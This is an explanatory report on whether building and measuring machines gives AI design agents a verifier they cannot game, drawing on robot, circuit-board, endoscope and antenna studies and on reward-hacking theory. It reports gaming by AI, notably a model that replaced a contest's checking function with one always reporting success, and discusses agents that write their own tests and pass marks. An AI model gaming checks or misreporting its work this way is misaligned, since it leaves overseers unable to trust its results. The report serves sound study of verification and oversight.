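# Whether physical testing gives machine-design agents a verifier they cannot game

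## What design agents do and how a machine is tested

A machine-design agent is an AI system that proposes, revises and submits designs for physical devices with little step-by-step human direction. It is usually a large language model (a program trained on text that can write prose and computer code) connected to engineering tools such as drawing programs, simulators and parts catalogues. A few agents also operate the machines that build and measure the device. Agents now design circuit boards, medical implants, aircraft and small robots, mostly in simulation.

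A verifier is the procedure that decides whether a submitted design meets its goal, giving it a pass, a fail or a score. For software, the verifier is usually a set of automatic tests, and AI models sometimes find ways to pass those tests without doing the intended task. A physical test means building a specimen of the design, running it under chosen conditions and measuring what happens. It looks harder to cheat because no agent can change the laws of physics. How much harder depends on what the test consists of and what people mean by a verifier that nobody can game.

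### What AI does and what people still decide

In December 2025 the company Quilter announced a working computer whose circuit boards its software had laid out. Layout means deciding where each component sits and what path every copper connection takes. Quilter's *Project Speedrun* reports that laying out 843 components on two boards took 27 hours of computing and 38.5 hours of cleanup by one engineer, against 428 hours quoted for the same layout by hand. People had already made the larger design choices. The engineer started from an existing evaluation platform by the chip maker NXP, and humans drew up the schematic, selected all the components and set the electrical, physical and manufacturing constraints, according to SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer*. An outside firm made the boards. The "week" in the publicity ran from schematic to manufacturing-ready files, according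 to I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World's First Computer Designed by AI* (2025), so it excludes fabrication and assembly. The physical test was to switch the computer on and use it. It started at the first attempt and ran Linux, a browser, video calls and a game.

MIT's JARVIS Challenge, in spring 2026, used AI as an adviser. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* reports that 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. The target was 50 to 100 pounds of thrust on ordinary jet fuel, in five runs of 60 seconds each. Students asked the models to compare engine layouts, explain design software and find suppliers, but chose the design, the materials and how to make each part themselves. Faculty oversaw safety.

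Two teams fired a complete engine. One of them, Fast and Fractured, relied heavily on AI to compare engine layouts and was the only finalist whose small test combustor lit on the first attempt. In its full engine, however, the rotor rubbed against its housing and seized. The winners, 811 Crew, had resisted using AI. Their engine started, switched over to jet fuel and produced net thrust. MIT AeroAstro gives no thrust figure or count of completed runs, so it is unclear whether the winning engine met the written target. Two engines are also too few to judge whether AI helped, and the winners knew more about turbomachinery to begin with. Manufacturing slowed every team. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said it limited the pace more than design and analysis did.

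Neither project involved a full machine-design agent, since people still decided what to build. By autumn 2026 agents were taking over more of those decisions, though most of the evidence comes from simulators. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands, with about 1,650 adjustable values and a budget of 15 simulations. The model cut the objective, a high percentile of the strain in the stent's bends, by 32%. A person still wrote the simulation set-up. The group also ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a separate, more detailed simulation that the agent never saw. That design was 25% better than the original on the agent's own objective, but its strain was only 14% lower in the detailed simulation.

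Agents have also designed larger machines in simulation. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) reports that the China Classification Society gave approval in principle to an agent's design for a 20-megawatt floating wind-turbine foundation, though the approval applies only to the design and not to a built structure. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) set agents 26 long engineering tasks. One is to design an electric aircraft, which a private simulator flies through 34 hidden conditions. On average, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, closed 54.6% of the gap between the starting solution and the estimated best attainable one.

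Fewer studies report hardware results. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents design small robots from brick-compatible parts, motors and a 3D-printed piece. The robots had to cross obstacles such as a ramp, a gap or a rope, and the researchers built 135 of the robots by hand. Fifteen early designs passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh. This difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap. An agent then corrected the simulator using bench measurements and films of real runs. After that, 66% of the benchmark designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real obstacles.

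In *JARVIS*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Georgia removed people from more of the work. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and is unconnected with the MIT challenge despite the name, designs, builds and tests a circuit board. A person asked for a notch filter, a circuit that removes one frequency, to remove the 60 Hz hum of American mains electricity. The agent set the numerical requirement and drew the board, and the person approved the plan in one sentence. The agent then operated the machines that printed, assembled, soldered and tested the board in 2 hours 39 minutes, while a person stood by the robot arm's emergency stop and touched nothing.

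### Gaming, in software and in machines

Gaming means scoring well on the verifier without delivering what the people who set the goal wanted, whether or not the agent intends it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) collects software cases from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one, a model had to produce solutions to programming-contest problems. It got a perfect score by replacing the function that checks solutions with one that always reports success, then submitting a trivial program for every problem.

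A designer could also game a machine's test in two ways. It could tamper with the measurement itself, as the model did with the checking function, or it could shape the machine to suit the test rather than the intended use. The second can happen without bad intent, because an agent that keeps whatever raises its score can end up with a design that depends on a simulator error or a peculiarity of the test bench, even if nobody has noticed the flaw.

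Physical tests also leave more for people to specify than software tests do. Software tests usually come with the code, cost little and can run after every edit. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that write programs for robots and laboratories, lists what is missing when the program acts on real objects. An instruction to open a drawer does not specify how far. Contact and sensor noise vary between trials, so one success does not show that the program works reliably. Somebody has to reset the surroundings before the next trial, and each trial takes machine time. The right test can also depend on the design. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), on agents that design mechanisms in simulation, gives the example of an alarm. A version driven by a falling weight needs someone to raise the weight, while one driven by a mainspring needs winding.

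A test regime is the choice of specimen, operating conditions, instruments, duration, calculation and pass mark. Some regimes use held-out conditions for final scoring, which are operating conditions the designer could not see or test against. The deployment gap is how much better a design scores on the conditions available during development than on the held-out ones.

### From physical event to verdict

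The JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines a *measuring chain* as the elements along a single signal path from a sensor to an output element, such as the path from a microphone through an attenuator, a filter and an amplifier to a voltmeter. Testing a design also requires deciding whether it succeeded, so the measurement chain in this report is longer. It runs from the physical event through the sensor, signal, recorded data and calculation to the judge, which is the person, rule or model that uses the measurements to decide. The Georgia circuit board is an example that shows each of these links.

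The physical event in this test is a voltage. An instrument feeds the board a 1-volt sine wave, and the board passes on part of it. Engineers call the instrument a real-time simulator because they normally use it to imitate a power grid, but the board and the voltages in this test are real.

The sensor is a set of contact tips that the robot arm presses onto gold pads, with cables leading to the instrument's inputs. Every sensor slightly disturbs what it measures. Here, the inputs draw a small current from the board, which lowers the output voltage.

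The instrument records the input and output voltages at a series of test frequencies, which the agent at first chose badly. Its plan had 25 frequencies, with none between 56.2 and 68.1 Hz, but the filter's notch, where it cuts the signal most, is at about 60.3 Hz. The largest cut the test would have measured was 29 decibels, to about one twenty-eighth of the input voltage. The requirement was 40 decibels, or one hundredth, so a correct board would have failed. The agent found the error when it simulated the test with a digital model of the bench, and the final plan had 96 frequencies, closely spaced around the notch.

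The calculation compares each recorded wave with a reference sine and cosine, and gives the ratio of output to input at every frequency.

The agent wrote the program that tested the board, and a board had to pass all four of the program's checks. The notch had to lie within 1 Hz of 60 Hz, and its edges had to lie within 10% of the design. The signal had to be cut by at least 40 decibels at 60 Hz and change by no more than 0.6 decibels at 1 Hz and 10,000 Hz, far from the notch. The finished board cut the 60 Hz hum by 50.6 decibels, to roughly one part in 340, but it failed because the signal at 1 Hz lost 1.29 decibels, or about 14%, where the limit allowed about 7%.

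The agent traced the failure to a heavier electrical load on the output than the design had assumed. Zhou and colleagues name two possible sources, the instrument's own input and leakage across the board. The measurements do not distinguish between them, so the measuring equipment may have caused part of the failure. An oscilloscope measured the same signals as a check and agreed closely, but it shared the test head and cable with the first instrument, so a fault there would have affected both. In the original run, the oscilloscope also captured only six of the 96 frequencies.

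RoboBuilder's chain is shorter and ended with researchers, who decided from film of each robot whether it had crossed the course. Each design had up to three tries and passed if one succeeded. At the two easier levels, 73% of the designs passed, while 68% of individual tries succeeded, so a stricter rule applied to the same films would have given a lower figure. The Georgia agent had far more control over its chain, because it wrote the test program, the calculation and the pass marks. Zhou and colleagues report no tampering, and the agent's program failed the agent's own board, but a less honest designer would have had plenty of opportunity to tamper.

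### Three meanings of "ungameable"

People who call a physical test ungameable may be making any of three claims:

- The claim about laws: no agent can alter the laws of physics.
- The claim about measurement: the recorded score cannot rise without a real improvement in the quantity measured.
- The claim about goals: the score cannot rise without giving people more of what they wanted.

People mostly disagree about the claims on measurement and goals, since nobody disputes the claim about laws. The claim about goals is harder to establish, because a test can measure the chosen quantity perfectly and still leave out something the buyer needed.

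An invented example makes the difference concrete. An agent must design a water pump with the highest possible efficiency, meaning the share of the power going into the pump's shaft that comes out as useful power in the water:

efficiency = (density × g × flow × head) / shaft power

g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Flow is the volume of water per second. Head is the height to which the pump could lift the water, which a test bench calculates from the rise in pressure. Suppose the bench records a water density of 1,000 kg/m³, a flow of 0.010 m³/s (ten litres a second), a head of 20 m and a shaft power of 2,600 W. The useful power is 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.010 × 20 = 1,962 W, and the efficiency is 1,962 / 2,600, or 75.5%. The other 638 W is lost to friction, turbulence and leakage inside the pump.

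The laws of physics constrain the agent, because no pump can put 1,962 W into the water while drawing less than that from its shaft. But the bench computes efficiency from measured flow, pressure and shaft power, so a flow meter that reads too high raises the score without any change to the pump. The 75.5% score also describes only a new pump at one flow and one head, while the buyer who asked for efficiency probably wanted low electricity bills for years, at whatever flows the site needs.

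There are three positions on what such a test is worth. The first is that building and measuring the pump ties the goal to something the agent cannot rewrite, so a high score is better evidence than any software score. The second is that the bench, its conditions and its formula are another specification written by people, and a capable designer can exploit the difference between a specification and what its writers wanted. The third is that physical tests work, but only as part of a larger check that also covers how people chose the conditions, who controls the instruments and what happens to the machine after the test.

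## The case that physical tests ground design goals

People who trust physical tests most argue that these tests ground a design goal because, when the score is a measurement of a real object, the only way to raise it is to build a better object.

### Nature as the training environment

Periodic Labs, a company that builds automated laboratories for AI models to run, has put this view most directly. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks in an environment and is trained towards whatever earns a high score, called a reward. Periodic wants the reward to come from a laboratory rather than from a program, as it does for mathematics and code. "Nature is our RL environment," Fedus said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist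 with Feedback from Reality*. The company uses experiments to correct simulators where they are wrong. Cubuk said that measured properties such as strength and toughness give a signal that is "hard to hack".

Periodic has a commercial interest in this view. The venture firm a16z led its $300 million funding round, and the interviewer, Anjney Midha, was an a16z partner. In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, Midha (2025) went further than the founders and wrote that when you predict a material's properties and then make it, "you know definitively whether you were right". The founders' own reasons for wanting a laboratory make this claim hard to accept. Fedus described a physical property whose published values spanned many orders of magnitude, and presumably most of those values came from measurements too. With its own laboratory, Periodic can control how measurements are made, which it can't do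 for published values.

The company also works on materials rather than machines. It plans to have robots mix and heat powders to search for new superconductors and magnets. One of its measures of progress is the highest temperature at which a material it has made superconducts. The record at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin. For a superconductor, that temperature is close to the goal itself. Few machines have a single number like that. For example, the pump buyer who wants low electricity bills for years doesn't have one.

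Engineers who test machines make a milder claim. Cameron McCord and Jason Hoch co-founded Nominal, which sells software for hardware-test data, so they gain when customers test more. In Sequoia Capital's *Physics Gets a Vote*, McCord recalled that around 2018 it was fashionable to try to simulate everything, and said this failed because physics gets a vote. The phrase suggests that physical evidence matters but isn't decisive. McCord wants engineers to combine simulation with sensor data, and warned that a faulty motor in a robot arm can spoil all the data from a test. Hoch argued that testing matters more when the stakes are higher: a parent might let a child play an untested video game designed by AI, but would want someone to test a toy.

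### Three arguments for grounding

**An agent cannot change the laws of physics the way it can edit a test file.** The model that METR caught replacing a checking function only had to edit some code, but no edit can make a pump deliver more power than it takes in. A real robot also lacks aids that a simulator can provide, such as saved states. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra controls simulated robots. It succeeded on 28% of the tests with only the robot's sensors and no resets, 53% when it could return to saved states as often as it liked, and 77% with full access to the simulator.

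This argument covers the physical event but not the rest of the measurement chain. The agent that designed the Georgia circuit board could not change how the board behaved, but it wrote the test program and set the pass marks. People have to set up rules and access controls to keep an agent away from the instruments.

**Engineers can measure a machine's performance without understanding its design.** They only need to know what to measure, whereas reviewing a drawing requires them to work out why the machine should work. This matters more as AI produces designs that people find hard to follow. A funding pitch, Manifund's *physics verification for ai generated hardware designs*, calls its project a bet on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot fully check themselves. An AI model proposes hardware, and a separate program checks it against textbook physics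 instead of asking another model for an opinion. The project has gone from a single bracket to a 44-piece engine. But the checker only calculates and builds nothing, so although it doesn't rely on another model's judgement, it lacks the contact with reality that Periodic has in mind.

Physical tests don't require anyone to understand a design, but if nobody knows why a machine works, it is hard to predict where it will stop working. Some evolved circuits, for example, depended on conditions in the laboratory where they evolved.

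**Designs that exploit simulator errors fail when someone builds them.** A simulated score has two parts:

S = R + E

A design's score in the simulator, S, is the sum of R, how the built machine would perform, and E, the simulator's error for that design (its sim-to-real gap). An agent that keeps the design with the highest S therefore favours designs with a large E as well as those with a large R.

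Suppose an agent tries 1,000 brackets in a simulator, all of which would really break at a load of 100 kilonewtons. The simulator's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 kilonewtons. On average, the highest simulated strength will be about 116 kilonewtons, compared with about 108 if the agent had tried only ten brackets. The longer search raises the score by about eight kilonewtons without making the bracket any stronger. Anyone who builds the winning bracket and loads it until it breaks will measure a strength near 100 kilonewtons.

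Agents will probably rely on simulators for some time, because engineers have little measured data to train them on. Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, on the hardware-engineering company P-1 AI, calls synthetic, physics-based data foundational for that reason. Errors in the simulator can then affect both the training data and the score.

### Controllers that failed on real robots

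Most of the hardware evidence for the argument about simulators concerns robot controllers, the programs that direct a robot's movements, rather than robot design.

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write reward functions for a small four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres a second. They trained controllers with these functions entirely in simulation, then ran the controllers on a 5-metre track in the laboratory. They compared this with Eureka, an earlier method that writes several reward functions, trains a controller with each and keeps refining whichever scores best in the simulator.

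| How the controller was trained | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.0 m/s |
| Reward and settings by human engineers | 1.32 m/s |
| DrEureka's reward, no domain randomisation | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka, average of 16 settings | 1.66 m/s |
| DrEureka, best of 16 settings | 1.83 m/s |

DrEureka differs from Eureka in two ways. It prompts GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward, such as a penalty on motor torque. It also uses domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical values during training so that the controller cannot rely on one exact set. With DrEureka's reward and no randomisation (third row of the table), the robot still walked at 1.21 m/s, so the reward seems to account for most of the difference.

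Ma and colleagues explain that a controller can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. They did not trace Eureka's failure to a particular simulator error, and an incomplete goal may have been partly responsible, since Eureka's instructions did not mention safety. Either way, a controller that could not walk had scored well in simulation.

The group also chose among the 16 DrEureka settings by testing all of them on the track with the real robot. Their simulated scores were not comparable because each setting used its own range of physical values. The 1.83 m/s is therefore the best of 16 results, and 1.66 m/s is a fairer estimate of what the method delivers.

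*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure. A coding agent developed controllers for a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip. The task was to steer the tip through a 10 mm hole in a piece of silicone, starting 5 cm away. The agent had recordings of two related skills: aiming at a target inside a pig's stomach and moving through a model colon. The researchers suggested combining them, so that the endoscope would line up with the hole and then advance. The agent found support for this idea in the recordings and wrote a controller that pushed forward once it had predicted little bending four times in a row. When the agent replayed recorded data through the controller, the controller pushed more often when the aim was good, as intended.

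The controller failed all 16 attempts on the real endoscope, and the operator had to use the emergency stop every time. It lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and had not learned to stop on contact. Recorded data stood in for reality here instead of a simulator, but the weakness is similar. The recordings contained only situations from earlier operation, and the new controller created different ones.

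The recordings were also easy to score well on. A dummy program that ignored the camera and repeated the previous recorded movement had a lower prediction error than the agent's best controller, although it could not have steered anything by itself.

The team then dropped the lunging controller. Later improvement came from a different controller, which uses a vision-language model (a model trained on both images and text) to interpret the camera's view. Its first version succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts, and three rounds of revision based on physical trials raised that to 8, then 14, then 17. A separate line of controllers that learned only from its own successes never exceeded 3 of 21, which suggests that the failed attempts were useful. But the two lines also had different instructions and motor settings, and Ng and colleagues say their comparison does not isolate the cause.

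The agent had little opportunity to tamper with the tests. It had no connection to the camera or motors while the robot was live, a human operator recorded each outcome, and independent reviewers of the videos agreed with the operator on every scored trial. The final controller succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts on windpipes from three pigs, while two human operators each succeeded in all 21.

RoboBuilder is still the closest evidence on machine design. The first 15 of its robots to pass in simulation never crossed the real course. This fits the same pattern, but the design is a robot's body rather than its controller.

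### Errors in simulators and errors in rules

*Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks. The group audited the benchmarks after finding that several methods for speeding up a robot-control model also raised its scores on some simulated tasks. These methods approximate the model's calculations, so they should do no better than the original.

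One limitation was incorrect physics. In the RoboTwin benchmark, a hammer weighed 1 gram, while a real one weighs about 600. On a fan-placing task, the fastest version of the model had succeeded 61% of the time and the original 40%. With the correct masses, the fastest version fell to 33% and the original only to 38%.

The group also compared movements in simulation with movements on a real two-armed robot. In simulation, two of the faster versions moved slightly more smoothly than the original, with 0.94 and 0.92 times its jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). On the real robot, they moved less smoothly, with 1.35 and 1.43 times the original's jerk. The simulator may have hidden this roughness because it adjusts the timing of each movement before carrying it out.

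Real hardware would correct both errors, because a real hammer has the right mass and a real arm shakes. The 22 bugs, however, are mistakes in the instructions, the starting scenes and the control of random settings. In one task, the instruction was to put a shoe on a mat, but the scoring rule also required the toe to point in a particular direction. In another, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the rule required it to be off. A laboratory that used real shoes and stoves with the same rules would make the same mistakes. The 22 bugs are therefore good evidence that simulated scores can mislead, but weak evidence that physical tests would do better.

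*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 faults in the scoring rules of three simulation benchmarks. Of these, 40 passed a robot that had not done the task, and 21 failed one that had. One robot that was supposed to place a computer mouse on a stand passed while still holding the mouse 21 cm up, because the rule checked whether the software had ordered the gripper to open, not whether the gripper had let go. A force sensor on a real gripper would catch this, but a real test bench that recorded only the command would not. Correcting the rules changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a single controller but did not change the rankings.

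Simulators can also be too strict. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines a group of tasks in which robots had to put objects into thin-walled containers. It traces many of the failures to a physics engine that registered contact where there was none. After the error was fixed, one controller succeeded 98 times out of 100, up from 89. An agent that filters its designs through such a simulator will discard some good ones, and hardware tests will reveal the loss only if some of the rejected designs are built too.

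### An antenna that nobody would have drawn

The antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) is a clearer example of a physical device that a computer designed and people then measured. The designer was a search program from the early 2000s and not a language-model agent. The mission's three satellites, each about half a metre across, needed antennas that could send and receive over a wide range of angles. The antennas also had to accept power from the transmitter without reflecting much of it back. Engineers describe the reflection with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 when nothing comes back:

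reflected share of power = ((VSWR − 1) / (VSWR + 1))²

ST5 required a VSWR below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency, which means reflecting less than 1% of the power.

Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, used evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of designs and make new ones by altering and combining the best. In one version, each design was a short program for adding and turning pieces of wire, and an electromagnetic simulator supplied the scores. To guard against designs that worked only in simulation, the group aimed for a slightly stronger signal than the mission required. They also scored each antenna several times with small random errors in its wires, to mimic manufacturing flaws, and kept the worst score.

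The antenna looked like a bent paper clip with four arms, a shape that expert designers "would likely not produce". Lohn and colleagues could test it without explaining the shape. They measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs stray radio waves, and reported that it met all the performance requirements. However, the measured VSWR was slightly above the limit. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the value would be acceptable once they had corrected it. They may well have been right, but the designers were deciding which of their own measurements to believe.

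While the antenna was going through its flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also needed to cover directions close to straight up. The four-armed design had a blind spot there, so it no longer suited the mission, although the measurements were as accurate as before. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team adapted the program and produced a new single-armed design in less than a month. Tests in the chamber at Goddard confirmed that it met the new requirements. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, and *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes their antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

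On a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, while a pair of conventional antennas from a contractor reached 38%. The comparison is not quite even because the contractor aimed for a different pattern of signal strength, which the mission's managers were willing to accept.

The antenna is good evidence that a measurement can confirm that a design works even when it looks strange to experts. It is weaker evidence that physical tests catch simulator errors, because the simulator was largely right. Radio waves around a bent wire are easier to simulate than slipping tyres or an endoscope pressing against silicone, so the sim-to-real gap is likely to be larger for machines with many parts that move and touch.

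### A final check or a training target

The antenna's designers used the chamber after the search had finished, so the program never received the test results as a score and could not adapt to the chamber's peculiarities. Periodic Labs proposes using the measurement itself as the training reward, which is riskier.

These studies treated the hardware result as the truth and measured how far the simulator or the recorded data departed from it. They show that hardware tests catch errors that simulators miss, but not how many errors the hardware tests themselves had. None of the studies examined whether an agent could exploit a hardware test.

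The formula S = R + E also applies to a test bench, where E is the bench's error. Suppose the bench that breaks the brackets has an error with a standard deviation of 1 kilonewton, and an agent has one copy of each of its 1,000 equally strong designs tested. The highest reading will be about 103, much closer to the true strength of 100 than the simulator's 116. If the error is random, a second copy of that bracket will usually test near 100. But if the error comes from the design, for instance because the clamp happens to support that shape, the second copy will also test at about 103.

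## The case that a physical test is one more specification

People who regard a physical test as one more specification start from cases in which every measurement is correct and the design is still not what anyone wanted. Suppose a test bench measured a bracket's breaking strength without error. An agent could then raise its score only by making the bracket stronger, but the bracket might still rust, weigh too much or crack after a million small loads that the bench never applied.

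### Value and score

The argument runs as follows:

1. People want some value from a design d. Call it V(d). It covers everything they care about over the machine's life, so nobody can measure all of it in advance.
2. The test regime returns a score, T(d), calculated from a few measurements under a few conditions.
3. T depends on fewer things than V does, so many designs share a score and differ in value.
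4. An agent that searches hard for a high T will find it wherever it lies, including among designs with a low V.
5. Physics fixes what happens during the test, but people choose which test to run.

If this is right, people can forget something that matters when they design a physical test, just as they can when they write a requirement or a set of software tests.

Suppose, for example, that the buyer of the water pump will run it for 4,000 hours a year at 10 litres a second and 4,000 hours at 5 litres a second, lifting the water 20 m in both cases. The bench tests pumps only at 10 litres a second. The figures are invented, and the table's last column ignores losses in the motor.

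| | Efficiency at 10 litres/s (tested) | Efficiency at 5 litres/s (untested) | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's old pump | 70% | 50% | 19,060 kWh |
| Pump A | 80% | 55% | 16,940 kWh |
| Pump B | 76% | 70% | 15,930 kWh |

Pump A wins the test, but pump B would use about 6% less electricity. The measurements were accurate and nobody cheated. The buyer could fix this by testing at both flows, but the test would still leave out wear, noise and dirty water.

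### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of this kind of reversal. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. J₁ is the reward people really care about, and J₂ is a proxy for it. The two are hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies both inequalities:

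J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Pumps A and B are such a pair if we take V as J₁ and T as J₂.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, which the owner values equally. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things if their combined value does not exceed that of any single thing it includes. Few pump tests would meet that standard, since a bearing that fails within a month outweighs a few percentage points of efficiency.

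The paper's main theorem concerns agents with a wide range of policies, including ones that choose actions at random with any probability. For these agents, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same score and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, suppose three policies are worth 0, 6 and 10 to the user and score 0, 4 and 10 on the proxy, so the order is the same on both. A policy that tosses a coin between the worst and the best is worth 5 and scores 5, so it scores higher than the middle policy but is worth less to the user. The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

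A second theorem guarantees that, apart from some degenerate cases, at least one useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies. But the test that engineers have might not be such a proxy.

Neither theorem applies directly to machines, because a design is not a policy and nobody chooses at random between a good pump and a bad one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that plan with a faulty simulator, and its geometric reasoning carries over to machines better. Suppose a machine has several adjustable dimensions, and T and V both change smoothly with them. At any given design, T and V each have a direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the dimensions raises T and lowers V. They will rarely coincide exactly, so almost every physical test is hackable in this sense.

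That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a reversal even if the loss is tiny or the agent would never come across the two policies. It also gives an excellent policy with a low score the same weight as a bad policy with a high score, although an agent that searches for high scores is much less likely to find the excellent one.

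Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) give a more worrying result about proxies that leave out some of the features people value. If the features compete for limited resources, optimising the proxy can make the true value arbitrarily low. The result depends on assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs, but these seem to fit engineering. A pump's parts compete for limited money, weight and space. An agent scored on efficiency at a fixed cost scores higher by spending less on the bearings, so the untested qualities can get worse as the score improves.

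### Four kinds of failure in a physical test

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. All four can occur in a physical test.

**Regressional** failure comes from random error, because choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors, as it did with the brackets. In the earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign of the four, because the design with the highest score is still the best choice. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that random error hardly seems to be what Goodhart's law was about.

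**Extremal** failure happens when the search reaches designs unlike those that made the test seem trustworthy. Water leaks back through the gap between a pump's spinning impeller and its housing, so a narrower gap raises efficiency. Among ordinary pumps, a narrow gap may also be a sign of careful manufacture, and therefore of a long life. But an agent that keeps narrowing the gap could produce a pump that performs superbly in an hour of testing on clean water, then seizes when grit gets in. Instruments have similar limits, such as Manheim and Garrabrant's example of wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds what they were built for.

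**Causal** failure happens when a change moves the measurement without moving the thing it normally indicates. Motors that run hot tend to fail early, so a tester might record the temperature of a motor's casing. A cooling fin next to the thermometer would lower the reading but barely cool the windings inside. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the measurements used to choose a wind farm's site can be accurate, but many windmills will change the wind there.

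Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a manufacturer that wants to sell pumps might send the laboratory one that its best technician assembled by hand. The test result would then be true of that specimen but not of the production-line pumps that customers get.

A machine-design agent may not belong in the adversarial group, since it may have no goal except the one its developers gave it. Manheim and Garrabrant include a case that fits better, the cobra effect. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The reward created the conflicting goal, and training or instructing an agent to maximise a test score could do the same. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret from the adversary, much as testers do with held-out conditions, but doubts that this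 would work against a superintelligent one.

### When building and testing does not reveal the problem

Engineers' standard reply to all this is to build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) accepts that this loop works well in most technical fields and asks when it breaks down. He is concerned with the safety of very powerful AI and uses machines mainly as analogies, but three of the failures he describes are relevant to physical tests.

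The first is that people can hide problems instead of fixing them. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. They remove some errors but also make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the remaining problems become harder to find. Rewarding an absence of visible problems is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it. An agent that revises a machine until no alarm sounds is under the same pressure.

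People may also not know what to look for. In an earlier post, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), someone asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that fits in a garage. The person builds it, finds that it works exactly as described and puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the person never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and the model would have said so truthfully if asked. Eventually other people work it out, and anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear weapon.

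The scenario is a useful test of the claim about goals because its physical test is perfect. The generator produces the promised power at the promised cost, and the instruments are accurate. Running it for more hours, in more kinds of weather, would not have helped, because the person overlooked a different use of the machine.

An AI could suggest which questions to ask, but people would still have to check its answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the stranger is performing a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to tell who is right without mixing the powder.

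Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and the damage to people's health would have shown up only in a test that ran for decades on a huge scale. But doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and some warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s. The question of harm had therefore been raised, and leaded petrol is a better example of a slow harm that an engine test would not measure.

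The third failure is getting what we measure. Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that trial and error is powerful for goals that people can measure easily and soon, and much weaker for others. A person can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime. This failure seems the least troubling for ordinary machines, because Wentworth says that people in other fields usually have a good idea of what they want, and this is mostly true of people who buy pumps.

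### Replies to the fusion example

Some commenters on the fusion post thought it proved very little. One pointed out that nothing is inherently safe, and that a useful argument has to show that a danger is likely or severe, not merely possible. Wentworth answered that if the designer makes a machine safe, there is one roll of the dice, but if safety depends on the users, there is a roll every time someone uses it, and sooner or later one comes out badly. The commenter replied that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen. If the rate keeps falling fast enough, the total number of accidents stays limited.

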